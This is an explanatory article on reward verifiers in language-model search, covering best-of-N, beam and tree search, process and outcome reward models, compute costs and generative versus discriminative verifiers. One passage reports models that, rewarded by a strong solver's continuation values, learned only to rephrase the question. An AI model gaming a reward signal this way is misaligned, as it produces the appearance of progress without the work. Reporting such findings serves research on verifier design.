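# Reward verifiers in search systems: speed, calibration and the combination of step scores

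## What a verifier does inside a search

A reward verifier is a model or program that scores the solutions a language model writes, so that a larger system can decide which to keep. Language models produce text by sampling, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. A search system therefore samples many whole or partial attempts, has the verifier score them, and devotes its remaining compute to those that score well. Most research on the subject uses mathematics problems with known answers, because these make it possible to check whether the search chose well. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists 42 verifier designs, from hand-written rules to models that reason at length before they judge.

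### Three searches on one problem

The *generator* is the language model that writes solutions. Suppose it is given this problem: "A bakery bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest into bags of 6. How many bags does it fill?" The generator writes its solution in *steps*, usually one line each: "4 × 12 = 48 rolls", then "48 − 30 = 18 rolls left", then "18 ÷ 6 = 3 bags". A *prefix* is the question together with the steps written so far. A *candidate* is any prefix or finished solution that the search compares with others when choosing which to keep.

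**Best-of-N** is the simplest procedure. The generator writes N complete solutions independently, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. Suppose N is 4. Three solutions give the answer 3 and score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. The fourth leaves out the sold rolls, gives the answer 8 and scores 0.90, so best-of-N returns 8. A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total. This variant returns 3, which has a total of 1.35, compared with 0.90 for 8. In both versions, the verifier scores only finished solutions, so its scores can't affect what the generator writes.

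**Beam search** brings the verifier in after every step. The recipe of Snell, Lee and colleagues in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) has two settings, a number of beams N and a beam width M. With N = 4 and M = 2, the generator first samples four opening steps, and the verifier scores the four resulting prefixes:

- "4 × 12 = 48 rolls" scores 0.80.
- "The 30 sold rolls would have filled 30 ÷ 6 = 5 bags" scores 0.60.
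- "There are 4 trays with 12 rolls each" scores 0.50.
- "4 + 12 = 16 rolls" scores 0.02.

The search keeps the best N/M prefixes, here the top two, and the generator writes M = 2 continuations of each, which makes four prefixes again. Scoring and pruning repeat until the solutions are finished or the search reaches a limit on rounds (40 in these experiments). The search then picks the answer by a score-weighted vote among the finished candidates. If the verifier underrates a good prefix and the search prunes it, the search cannot return to it later.

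Lookahead search is meant to give each pruning decision more information. The generator extends each prefix by up to k steps, always choosing the most probable next word, and the verifier scores the end of that extension instead of the prefix itself. This requires roughly k + 1 times as much generation.

**Tree search** in the fuller sense keeps the prefixes it has passed over and can return to them. Its best-known form is Monte Carlo tree search, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey across many language-model systems. Each cycle selects a promising prefix, has the generator extend it, has the verifier score the extension, and passes that score back up to every prefix on the path. A standard selection rule picks the child with the largest value of

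average score + c · √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to child),

where the second term favours branches the search has seldom tried and the constant c sets how strongly. In the bakery problem, the opening "48 rolls" starts at 0.80. The search extends it and gets "48 − 30 = 28 rolls left", which scores 0.10. The average for that opening drops to 0.45, below the 0.60 of the sold-rolls opening, so the next cycle goes there. Some systems pass back the maximum instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend that for code, where running the tests gives a plain pass or fail, and averages for mathematics, where single scores are noisier.

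### From scoring solutions to scoring steps

Best-of-N can work with one score per finished solution, which an *outcome reward model* (ORM) provides. An ORM is a learned verifier trained on whole solutions marked right or wrong. Beam search and tree search have to judge unfinished solutions, usually with a *process reward model* (PRM), which gives a score after each step.

The ORM came first. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps each. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, marked each one by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with the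 number of samples up to about 400, then began to fall. They suspected this was because larger pools also contain more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Early results showed little benefit from step-level supervision. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems and trained a PRM on the marks. Reranking with the PRM left 14.1% of final answers wrong, compared with 14.8% with an ORM. They also tried choosing the best candidate after every step, as a search would, but this was one to two percentage points worse than ranking finished solutions.

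*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels than earlier work, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a competition-level benchmark. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, its PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting at every N, and its lead grew with N. The large PRM and ORM were trained on different data, so this comparison alone could not show that the step labels caused the improvement. A smaller experiment that varied only the kind of supervision also favored the PRM. All of these experiments used best-of-N, so the step scores served only to rank finished solutions.

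Snell and colleagues then put such a model inside the search and compared procedures at equal generation budgets of up to 256 samples. Beam search was well ahead of best-of-N at small budgets and often behind it at large ones, while lookahead generally did worst for the compute it used. They had first tried the labels of Lightman and colleagues but found them largely ineffective for their own generator, so they trained their PRM on *rollouts*, which are sampled completions of a prefix. This method, taken from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), needs no human labels and also changes what a step score means.

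### Two meanings of a step score

A *step-correctness score* is the estimated probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. The condition matters because it is unclear whether a step is correct when it follows validly from a mistake, as "28 ÷ 6 is about 4.7" does when it follows from a false line. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore labels each solution with the position of its first error, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assigns correctness to prefixes instead of isolated steps, so a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues.

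A *continuation value* is the estimated probability that a given generator, continuing from a prefix, reaches a correct answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) writes it as

q = Pr(final answer is correct | prefix, generator)

and estimates it as K/N when K of N rollouts succeed. The generator is part of the definition. Replace it with a stronger one and the same prefix has a different value.

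Take a generator that solves the bakery problem half the time when it starts from the bare question. Its four opening steps might then look like this:

| Opening step | Step-correctness score | Continuation value | Change from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | 0.98 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| The 30 sold rolls would have filled 5 bags | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| There are 4 trays with 12 rolls each | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |
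| 4 + 12 = 16 rolls | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.48 |

The third opening only restates the problem. It has the highest step-correctness score of the four because it is true, but its continuation value is the same as the bare question's because it makes no progress toward the answer. A beam search that keeps two prefixes retains the restatement and drops the sold-rolls opening if it ranks by step correctness, and does the reverse if it ranks by continuation value.

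Lightman and colleagues ran into the problem while collecting labels. Their annotators could mark a step "neutral" if it was correct but made no progress. In an early phase, when the annotators extended solutions one step at a time, many solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. Yet best-of-N results were nearly the same whether the scoring counted these steps as good (78.2%) or bad (77.4%). This is as expected, since a finished solution must have made progress, while a prefix need not have made any. *VersaPRM* (2025) also labels correct but redundant steps separately, as "OK" rather than "GOOD".

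Continuation value can still give a high score to a step that adds nothing. If a generator solves the bakery problem 95% of the time both before and after the restatement, the restatement scores 0.95, about as high as a useful step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that models rewarded with the continuation values of a strong solver learned only to rephrase the question. They instead score progress, which is how much a step changes the value (the last column of the table). They measure it with a second model of moderate ability, because the success rate of a very strong or very weak model stays near 100% or zero after almost any step. Beam search on a weighted sum of value and progress was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM at the same budget.

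The two scores also differ on wrong steps. A generator may write "48 − 30 = 28" and then continue with the correct value, 18, so rollouts from that prefix will make the error look harmless. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, identify this as a main source of noise when rollouts are used in place of correctness labels. It is not rare on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark of olympiad-level questions on which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning.

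In some tasks, step correctness is close to useless for search. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) searches for ways to make 24 from four given numbers, keeping the five best candidates at each step. Any legal move, such as 13 − 9 = 4, is correct arithmetic, so the verifier, a prompted language model, instead rates each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" based on whether it can still lead to 24.

The literature uses the name "process reward model" (PRM) for both kinds of score, so readers have to check the training labels to know which kind a model gives. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name for models that judge correctness and call the other kind value models. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the PRM's score as the probability of eventual success, on the grounds that a search must judge a prefix before its continuation exists. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language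 Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a PRM by the correctness of each step but trains it on rollouts.

### What the search requires

**Speed.** A search calls the verifier to score every candidate in every round. Many PRMs are *discriminative*, meaning they read a solution and output scores without writing any reasoning. They can score all the steps of a finished solution in a single pass. In beam search they need a new pass each round because the later steps do not exist yet, and the generator must wait for the scores before it continues. A *generative* verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score, makes each wait longer. Wei and colleagues warn that when checking uses most of the available compute, little is left for exploring, and simple reranking may be the better choice.

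**Calibration.** Scores are *calibrated* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that scores of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. For step-correctness scores, "right" means that the step is correct; for continuation values, it means that the generator goes on to reach the correct answer. Best-of-N and plain beam search use only the order of the scores, so they don't need calibration. Other decisions depend on the size of the scores. Squaring the four scores from the best-of-N example preserves their order but changes the result of the vote: the three solutions that answer 3 now total 0.61, less than the wrong solution's 0.81. The same kind of distortion can affect averages in tree search and any fixed threshold for abandoning a prefix. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong once its probability of being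 bad passed 20%, because the large PRM was slightly biased towards accepting steps. A verifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to rank candidates, for example if it gives every candidate 0.5 when half of them are right.

**Combinability.** A PRM gives a ten-step solution ten scores, which the search must combine into one number to compare the solution with a six-step rival. The formula for doing this is the *aggregation rule*, and early systems used different ones. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, Wang and colleagues took the lowest, and Snell and colleagues used only the last. The rules differ partly because the scores can mean different things. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, conditional on the steps before it, their product is the probability that the whole solution is sound. If the scores are continuation values, the one after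 the last step already covers the entire path, and multiplying it by the earlier values would count the same uncertainty several times.

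## How many calls a search makes and what they cost

### Counting the calls

A verifier call here means scoring one candidate once. Best-of-N makes N calls. In beam search, the number of calls is the number of prefixes kept, times the number of extensions tried for each, times the number of steps. A search that keeps 8 prefixes and tries 8 extensions of each scores 64 candidates per step, so a 10-step solution takes 640 calls and a 24-step solution takes 1,536.

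These totals assume that the first round also has 64 candidates, as in the recipe of Snell and colleagues. *MASPRM* (2025), which runs beam search over language-model agents that take turns on a problem, samples fewer openings and counts

calls = B₂ + (D − 1) · B₁ · B₂,

where B₁ is the number of prefixes kept, B₂ the number of extensions of each and D the number of steps. For the ten-step search this gives 8 + 9 × 64 = 584. The formula counts generator calls, but each extension needs one score, so it gives the verifier's calls too.

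Restarts and wider beams raise the total number of calls into the thousands. Running the 24-step search three times from fresh openings takes 4,608 calls. Snell and colleagues' largest budget, 256 candidates per round for up to 40 rounds, allows 10,240 calls.

### From calls to compute

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) therefore count 2 operations per parameter per token in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*. A verifier with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations for each token it reads.

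How many tokens it reads depends on what the system does with the earlier steps. Suppose each step is 100 tokens long, and ignore the question itself. The simplest system sends the verifier the whole prefix every time. A candidate has 100 tokens after the first step, 200 after the second and 1,000 after the tenth, so over ten steps the verifier reads

64 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 352,000 tokens.

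Most of this is text the verifier has already read. In these models the computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a step leaves all the earlier results unchanged. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, explains how systems save two sets of numbers for each token, its keys and values, in a *KV cache* and reuse them when processing later tokens. The verifier then reads each new step only once, for a total of 64 × 100 × 10 = 64,000 tokens.

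| | 10 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier calls | 640 | 1,536 |
| Tokens read, whole prefix every time | 352,000 | 1,920,000 |
| Tokens read, stored states reused | 64,000 | 153,600 |
| Operations, whole prefix every time | 4.9 quadrillion | 26.9 quadrillion |
| Operations, stored states reused | 0.9 quadrillion | 2.2 quadrillion |

For T steps of equal length, rereading takes (T + 1)/2 times as much compute as reuse, so the gap widens as solutions get longer. The generator writes the same 64,000 tokens in the ten-step search. If the generator also has 7 billion parameters, a verifier that reuses the verifier's own saved states doubles the total compute, and one that rereads everything multiplies it by 6.5. In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an equally large verifier roughly doubles the compute even when it rereads, but their searches score only at the handovers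 between a few agents, so there is less to reread.

The rule of two operations leaves out the attention calculation, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. Pope and colleagues find that this adds little computation in large models. Kuang and colleagues object that attention computation grows with the square of the text's length and dominates the total in very long solutions, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The rule is good enough at 1,000 tokens.

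Reuse saves compute but takes up memory. For Llama 2 13B, an older open model, How To Scale Your Model calculates a cache of 6.7 GB for 8,192 tokens, or about 0.8 MB per token. At the tenth step, 64 separate copies of a 1,000-token candidate would take about 52 GB, twice as much as the model's parameters. But candidates with the same parent can share its states, so the system can store just 8 parents of 900 tokens and 64 new steps of 100 tokens, which is 13,600 tokens or about 11 GB. The verifier normally needs its own cache, although Kuang and colleagues train a verifier that reads the generator's cache. When memory runs out, the system discards some states and has to recompute them later, so a real search can fall anywhere between the two cases in the table.

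### Why reading is faster than writing

A model can take much longer to write 100 tokens than to read them, even when the number of operations is the same. Writing them takes 100 passes through the model, because each token depends on the ones before it. The model can read all 100 in a single pass because they are available at the start. Each pass moves the model's parameters from memory to the processor, and when a pass handles few tokens, this takes far longer than the arithmetic.

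The guide's example is Google's TPU v5e chip, which performs 197 trillion operations per second and moves 820 billion bytes per second. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 GB. Loading it takes about 17 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes as long as the loading only when a pass handles about 240 tokens. Writing a 100-token step requires a pass for each token and therefore takes about 1.7 seconds, while reading it requires only one pass and takes about 17 milliseconds.

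A search narrows this gap, because the generator writes all 64 candidates in parallel and each load of the parameters serves 64 tokens. Writing the whole round still takes 1.7 seconds, but the verifier now reads 6,400 tokens, which takes about 0.45 seconds. Over ten steps, with one chip for each model, writing takes 17 seconds and reading takes 4.5 seconds with stored states or 25 seconds without them. These figures are idealised, because real chips run below their peak and also spend time loading the cache. By these estimates, a verifier as large as the generator would take about a fifth of the run time if it reuses states and more than half if it rereads earlier steps.

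Measurements from a real system are close to the lower figure. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with a generator and a PRM of 7 billion parameters each, on software that reuses stored states. Writing took about 2.3 times as long as scoring, and other work took 7% of the total time, so the verifier took about 28%. Even if scoring had taken no time, this search would have been only about 1.4 times faster.

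The share changes with the sizes of the two models and with how often the search asks for scores:

- In best-of-N the verifier reads each solution once. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) estimates 48 to 60 GPU-hours for writing 92,160 math solutions and 4 to 6 for scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, or about a tenth as much.
- Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*, paired a verifier of 7 billion parameters with a generator of 1.5 billion. As the number of candidates grew, scoring came to take nearly as long as writing. By the rule of two operations the verifier does almost five times the generator's work per token, so it was still getting through that work much faster.
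- *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) scores a solution again at each intermediate answer. A 7-billion-parameter PRM added substantial delay there, because it needed a full pass every time.
- *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) scores candidates from internal states that the generator has already computed. Scoring and managing the tree together took 0.97% of the run time.

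All of these verifiers only read. Generative verifiers also write, so they lose most of this advantage.

### Equal calls, unequal run times

Because writing depends heavily on memory, two searches can make the same number of calls and perform the same number of operations, yet run at different speeds. In the last round of the ten-step search, the generator writes 6,400 new tokens regardless of how much the 8 surviving prefixes overlap. If the prefixes share their first 800 tokens and differ only in the ninth step, the system stores 8,000 tokens in that round. If they have been separate since the first step, it stores 13,600.

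In *ETS*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with a 34-billion-parameter generator, a PRM of the same size and 256 candidates per round. They compared beam search with REBASE, which gives every candidate some continuations and gives more to those that score well. REBASE was more accurate because it explored more varied solutions. It made about as many calls as beam search and used about as many operations, but ran much more slowly because its candidates had less text in common and so needed a larger cache. A large cache slows the search because the chip has more data to load for every token, fewer candidates fit in a batch, and the system may have to discard states and compute them again.

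Their own method, ETS, takes memory into account when it prunes. At each step it picks the set of candidates that maximises

share of REBASE weight kept − λ_b · share of tree nodes kept + λ_d · share of clusters covered.

The first term favours candidates with high verifier scores. The second penalises branches that need their own stored states, and the constant λ_b sets the strength of the penalty. The third uses a small language model to group steps that mean the same thing, such as two phrasings of the formula for average speed, and rewards the search for keeping at least one candidate from each group. The search can then drop a rephrasing without losing a distinct idea.

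With 256 candidates on a 500-problem subset of MATH, ETS reduced cached state by a factor of 1.8 compared with REBASE and increased throughput by a factor of 1.4. Its accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 52.0% for REBASE. Hooper and colleagues chose the largest λ_b that lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2%, so the similar accuracy is partly a result of the tuning. The speedup is smaller than the memory saving because loading the cache is only part of the work.

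### Why every round waits for its slowest candidate

So far the arithmetic has assumed that all steps are equally long. In practice their lengths vary, and this causes delays that a count of operations misses. The bakery search from the previous section, which writes four openings and keeps two, shows how:

1. The generator starts all four openings at once.
2. The short ones finish first. "4 + 12 = 16 rolls" is complete while the generator is still writing "The 30 sold rolls would have filled 30 ÷ 6 = 5 bags". The finished openings leave empty places in the batch, but each pass takes almost as long as before because it still has to load all the parameters.
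3. When the last opening is complete, the verifier scores all four. If both models share one processor, the generator stops in the meantime.
4. The search ranks the scores and keeps the best two. Only now can the generator start on the second step.

The search cannot safely choose which openings to extend until it has scored all of them. If the three short openings score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.02, it might extend the first two, but the long one could then score 0.60 and take second place from the opening that scored 0.50.

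The longest candidate therefore determines how long the round takes. If the 64 candidates of the larger search average 100 tokens but one runs to 300, writing them takes 5.1 seconds, instead of 1.7 if all were 100 tokens long. The generator's total compute and the amount of text the verifier reads are the same in both cases, so a verifier that used less compute would not shorten this delay.

Jeong and colleagues measured waiting time on 100 problems from each of three math benchmarks, which ranged from GSM8K to olympiad questions. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier, and ran one problem at a time on a single A100 GPU with 4 or 8 candidates per round. Median waiting time was about 20% to 55% of the total run time, and it was higher on harder problems. These searches were small, and a wider search is more likely to include a very long step.

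In Monte Carlo tree search, each cycle needs the score from the one before, so the cycles have to run in sequence. *Breaking the Reward Barrier* (Zhong, Huang et al., 2026) found that such searches often need hundreds of steps of 50 to 100 tokens each. With so few tokens in each pass, the processor spends most of its time loading parameters.

### Working ahead of the scores

Several systems reduce the waiting by *speculation*. They start a candidate's next step as soon as its current step is finished, before the next pruning. If the candidate survives, part of its next step already exists; otherwise, the system throws the extra text away.

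Chen and colleagues built such a system in 2025 for edge devices, which run models locally instead of in a data center. Their device had one consumer graphics card, whose 24 GB of memory had to hold both models and their caches. When a candidate finishes early, the system uses the free slot to generate speculative text, starting with candidates that scored well on the previous step. If this produces a complete extra step, the verifier reads both steps in one request. The system also processes candidates with the same parent together, so their shared states stay in memory.

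Another saving comes from giving the generator more memory than the verifier. The verifier reached 80% of its top speed with less than 1 GB of cache, while the generator needed five to ten times as much to reach 80% of its own. With 8 to 512 candidates, the full system produced useful text 2.2 times as fast on average as a standard setup and cut the time to complete a problem by 38% to 68%. Verifier time fell by 75% to 85%, and writing time by 36% to 66%. The near-equal split of time between scoring and writing reported above comes from this improved system, so the verifier's share was probably larger before the changes.

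Zhong and colleagues extended speculation to Monte Carlo tree search. A prefix's average score changes little from one cycle to the next, so their system can predict the next several selections and start writing them in parallel. This made tree searches 1.8 to 3 times faster, compared with 1.2 to 1.9 times for searches that already write many candidates per round. A separate rule that ends the search early once one answer has a clear lead accounts for a factor of about 1.2 in the gain. Average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Only some of the tests used a trained verifier; for the newer generators, the system took scores from the generator's own word probabilities.

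The speedups shrink when a server handles many problems at once, because other users' requests can fill the idle capacity. Jeong and colleagues show that with more than eight problems running at once, the simplest form of speculation was slower than waiting. It doubled the number of active candidates, from about three to six per problem with a beam of four, and made two to three times as many verifier calls. The calls also arrived one by one instead of in efficient batches, and each interrupted the generator.

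Their remedy, a serving system called SpecScale, has three parts. First, it drops a candidate as soon as enough others have beaten its score. In the bakery search, once two openings have scored 0.80 and 0.60, an opening that scores 0.50 can't survive, whatever the last one scores. Second, it computes the identical words at the start of candidates once and splits the candidates only where their words differ. Between 25% and 50% of the generated tokens were shared by several candidates. Third, it delays scoring until about 2,048 tokens of requests have accumulated, the point at which the verifiers reached full speed. It scores sooner if all the candidates from one parent are ready or if a problem's requests have already been delayed several times. Doubling the threshold to 4,096 tokens made the system slower than having no delay, because finished candidates waited too long for their scores.

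On MATH problems with 8 candidates per round, SpecScale had 1.51 times the throughput of ordinary beam search with the 3-billion-parameter generator and 1.43 times with a 7-billion-parameter one. It also outperformed the edge system's speculative techniques. Jeong and colleagues rebuilt those techniques for a server, leaving out the parts meant for scarce memory. With the smaller generator, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points across the three benchmarks.

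One of SpecScale's shortcuts ends the round once enough candidates have the maximum score of 1.0. This can change which candidates survive, because it discards the rest, including any that would have tied. The Qwen verifier gave 1.0 to a large fraction of steps, so the shortcut applied often. The Llama verifier gave fewer perfect scores, and early dropping alone was not enough to make speculation faster than ordinary beam search with the 3-billion-parameter Llama generator.

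## Scoring at once or reasoning first: results at equal budgets

Generative verifiers write an analysis before scoring, so with the same compute budget, a search that uses one can score fewer candidates than a search that uses a discriminative verifier of the same size. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the analyses improve the scores.

### How each kind produces a score

A discriminative verifier is usually a language model with a new last layer. The original layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the new one gives a single number, the score. Some verifiers keep the original layer and use the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the score.

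A generative verifier can use the same probability, but takes it after its own written analysis:

score = Pr("Yes" | question, candidate, analysis).

One solution to the bakery problem ignores the sold rolls and answers 8. A verifier that reasons first might write "30 of the 48 rolls were sold, but the solution divides all 48 by 6", after which it is almost certain to answer "No". A discriminative verifier has to detect the omission in a single pass.

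Because the analysis is sampled text, the verifier might miss the omission on another attempt. Many systems therefore write several analyses of each candidate and average the scores. If four analyses give 0.05, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.03, the average is 0.25, so the candidate still scores low despite the one bad analysis.

### What the analyses cost in candidates

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the cost of all this text in solutions. If the same model writes S solutions and V analyses of each, and an analysis is λ times as long as a solution, the total is

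C = S(1 + λV).

The trained verifiers wrote analyses up to twice as long as the solutions, so λ, the ratio of analysis length to solution length, was 2. Generating eight solutions with four analyses each therefore took as much compute as generating 8 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 72 solutions. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no verifier, could use the same compute to generate 72 solutions. The formula leaves out the compute for reading the solutions, so the comparison slightly favours the verifier.

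Earlier comparisons had given both methods the same number of solutions. On that basis, a verifier that wrote 32 analyses per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each of those solutions cost as much as 65 unverified ones. With all the text counted, majority voting won at small budgets and the verifier won only at very large ones:

| Generator and test | Compute needed to match majority voting | Largest gain over majority voting | Compute needed for that gain |
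|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and QwQ-32B is a model that reasons at length before answering. The verifier overtakes majority voting because majority voting stops improving, at about 128 solutions in the first row. When the most common answer is wrong, more samples don't help majority voting, but a good verifier can still pick out a rare correct answer. This matters most on hard problems, and the relative gain reached 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

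An untrained model prompted to check solutions needed up to 16 times as much compute as a trained verifier to reach the same accuracy. For the trained Llama verifier, the best number of solutions grew with compute C as C^0.57, and the best number of analyses per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many analyses of each.

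### A small discriminative verifier against Heimdall

Singhi and colleagues used the verifier for best-of-N, which ignores how many solutions reach the same answer. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, combined the verifier's scores with the vote. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier on math problems that ten models had each answered once, leaving out problems that all ten got right or all ten got wrong. Training rewarded the verifier for scoring each correct solution above each incorrect one. The verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, because including the long reasoning before it made the verifier's choices worse.

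They tested the score-weighted vote from the first section and a rule called pessimistic verification, which gives each answer the value

average score of its solutions − α · ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of solutions, n is how many of them give this answer, and α is 0.5. The penalty is larger for answers with little support. It doesn't always rescue the majority: in the best-of-N example with the bakery, the wrong answer 8 still wins by 0.55 to 0.28, although the weighted vote returns the correct 3.

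The generator was a reasoning model of 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With 32 solutions per problem, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
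| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On all three math tests, trusting the verifier alone was worse than not using it. Its scores helped only when combined with the vote.

The generative competitor was Heimdall, which Shi and Jin published in 2025. It is a trained version of the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. It also used pessimistic verification, so both systems took account of the vote. Montgomery and colleagues counted all the operations for writing and checking solutions, including attention, and timed each stage on one H100 GPU. For 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem, the averages were:

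| Stage | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 20 quadrillion | 1,434 s |
| Scoring with the small verifier | 0.41 quadrillion | 1.7 s |
| Heimdall, two analyses of each | about 62 quadrillion | 3,424 s |

The small verifier adds 2% to the operations and 0.1% to the time. Analyzing each solution once with Heimdall takes 76 times as many operations as scoring it with the small verifier. Much of that difference comes from Heimdall's size, since it has about 21 times as many parameters. The gap in time is far wider because Heimdall generates its analyses one token at a time.

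Heimdall performed best for the compute it used when it analyzed each solution twice. The next table compares that setting with the small verifier at equal total budgets. The numbers of solutions are estimates based on measured compute, and the last column shows the difference in accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Budget per problem | Solutions with the small verifier | Solutions with Heimdall | Lead of the small verifier |
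|---|---|---|---|
| 5 quadrillion operations | 8 | 2 | 6.1 points |
| 10 quadrillion operations | 16 | 4 | 2.5 points |
| 22 quadrillion operations | 34 | 9 | Heimdall overtakes |
| 13.8 minutes | 17 | 1 | 15.3 points |
| 15.7 minutes | 20 | 4 | 2.8 points |
| 22.5 minutes | 30 | 7 | Heimdall overtakes |

The small verifier's 15.3-point lead over Heimdall, reported in Montgomery and colleagues' abstract, comes from a budget that lets Heimdall check only about one solution, which leaves it nothing to choose from. With two more minutes, Heimdall can check four, because the GPU generates four solutions in almost the same time as one, and the lead falls to 2.8 points. Heimdall is ahead at budgets above 22.5 minutes, even with about a quarter as many solutions. With only one analysis per solution, it did not overtake the small verifier at any number of solutions up to 128.

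There is more evidence that the small verifier beats majority voting than that it beats Heimdall. It beat majority voting on all four tests, which have 596 questions in total, but its advantage over Heimdall comes only from AIME 2025, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Heimdall is also both generative and much larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of verifier type from that of size. A discriminative verifier of Heimdall's size might have done better than the small one, but it would have used more compute.

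Both studies divide a budget between more solutions and more checking. A system could also use it to let the generator think longer before its first answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) calls this the most important baseline in its experiments and recommends that such comparisons include it and count verifier calls in both tokens and latency.

### What a written analysis adds

Generative verifiers need far less labelled data than discriminative ones, because they build on reasoning skills the language model already has. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a step-by-step verifier called ThinkPRM on 1,000 written analyses. They had a reasoning model check solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset and kept only the analyses whose verdict on every step matched the human label. This used about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000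 for a discriminative PRM trained from the same base model.

Without this small amount of training, the models often tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves endlessly or ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Small changes to the prompt's wording also shifted their results by three to four points.

In best-of-N on math problems, ThinkPRM matched or beat the discriminative PRM at every number of solutions. Its lead was larger on subjects outside its training, at 8% on graduate-level physics and 4.5% on programming. In beam search on 100 MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM was more than 7% more accurate than the best published discriminative PRM tested. Averaging four analyses of each candidate added more than 5 points.

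These comparisons use equal numbers of candidates, not equal compute. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM at equal compute only with majority voting. The two performed about equally well at small budgets, and ThinkPRM was clearly better at large ones. This result is more favourable to generative verification than those of Singhi and colleagues, but in both studies generative verification has an advantage only at larger budgets.

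Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, isolated the effect of reasoning. Their verifier writes an analysis of each step and a short program to check it, then runs the program and gives a verdict. They trained it on 23,000 examples and tested it on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a math solution. The F1 score is high only if the verifier both finds errors and accepts correct solutions.

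| Verifier with 7 billion parameters, unless stated | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, verdict without analysis | 23,000 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM, one analysis | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, average of eight | 23,000 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, discriminative | about 344,000 | 73.5 |
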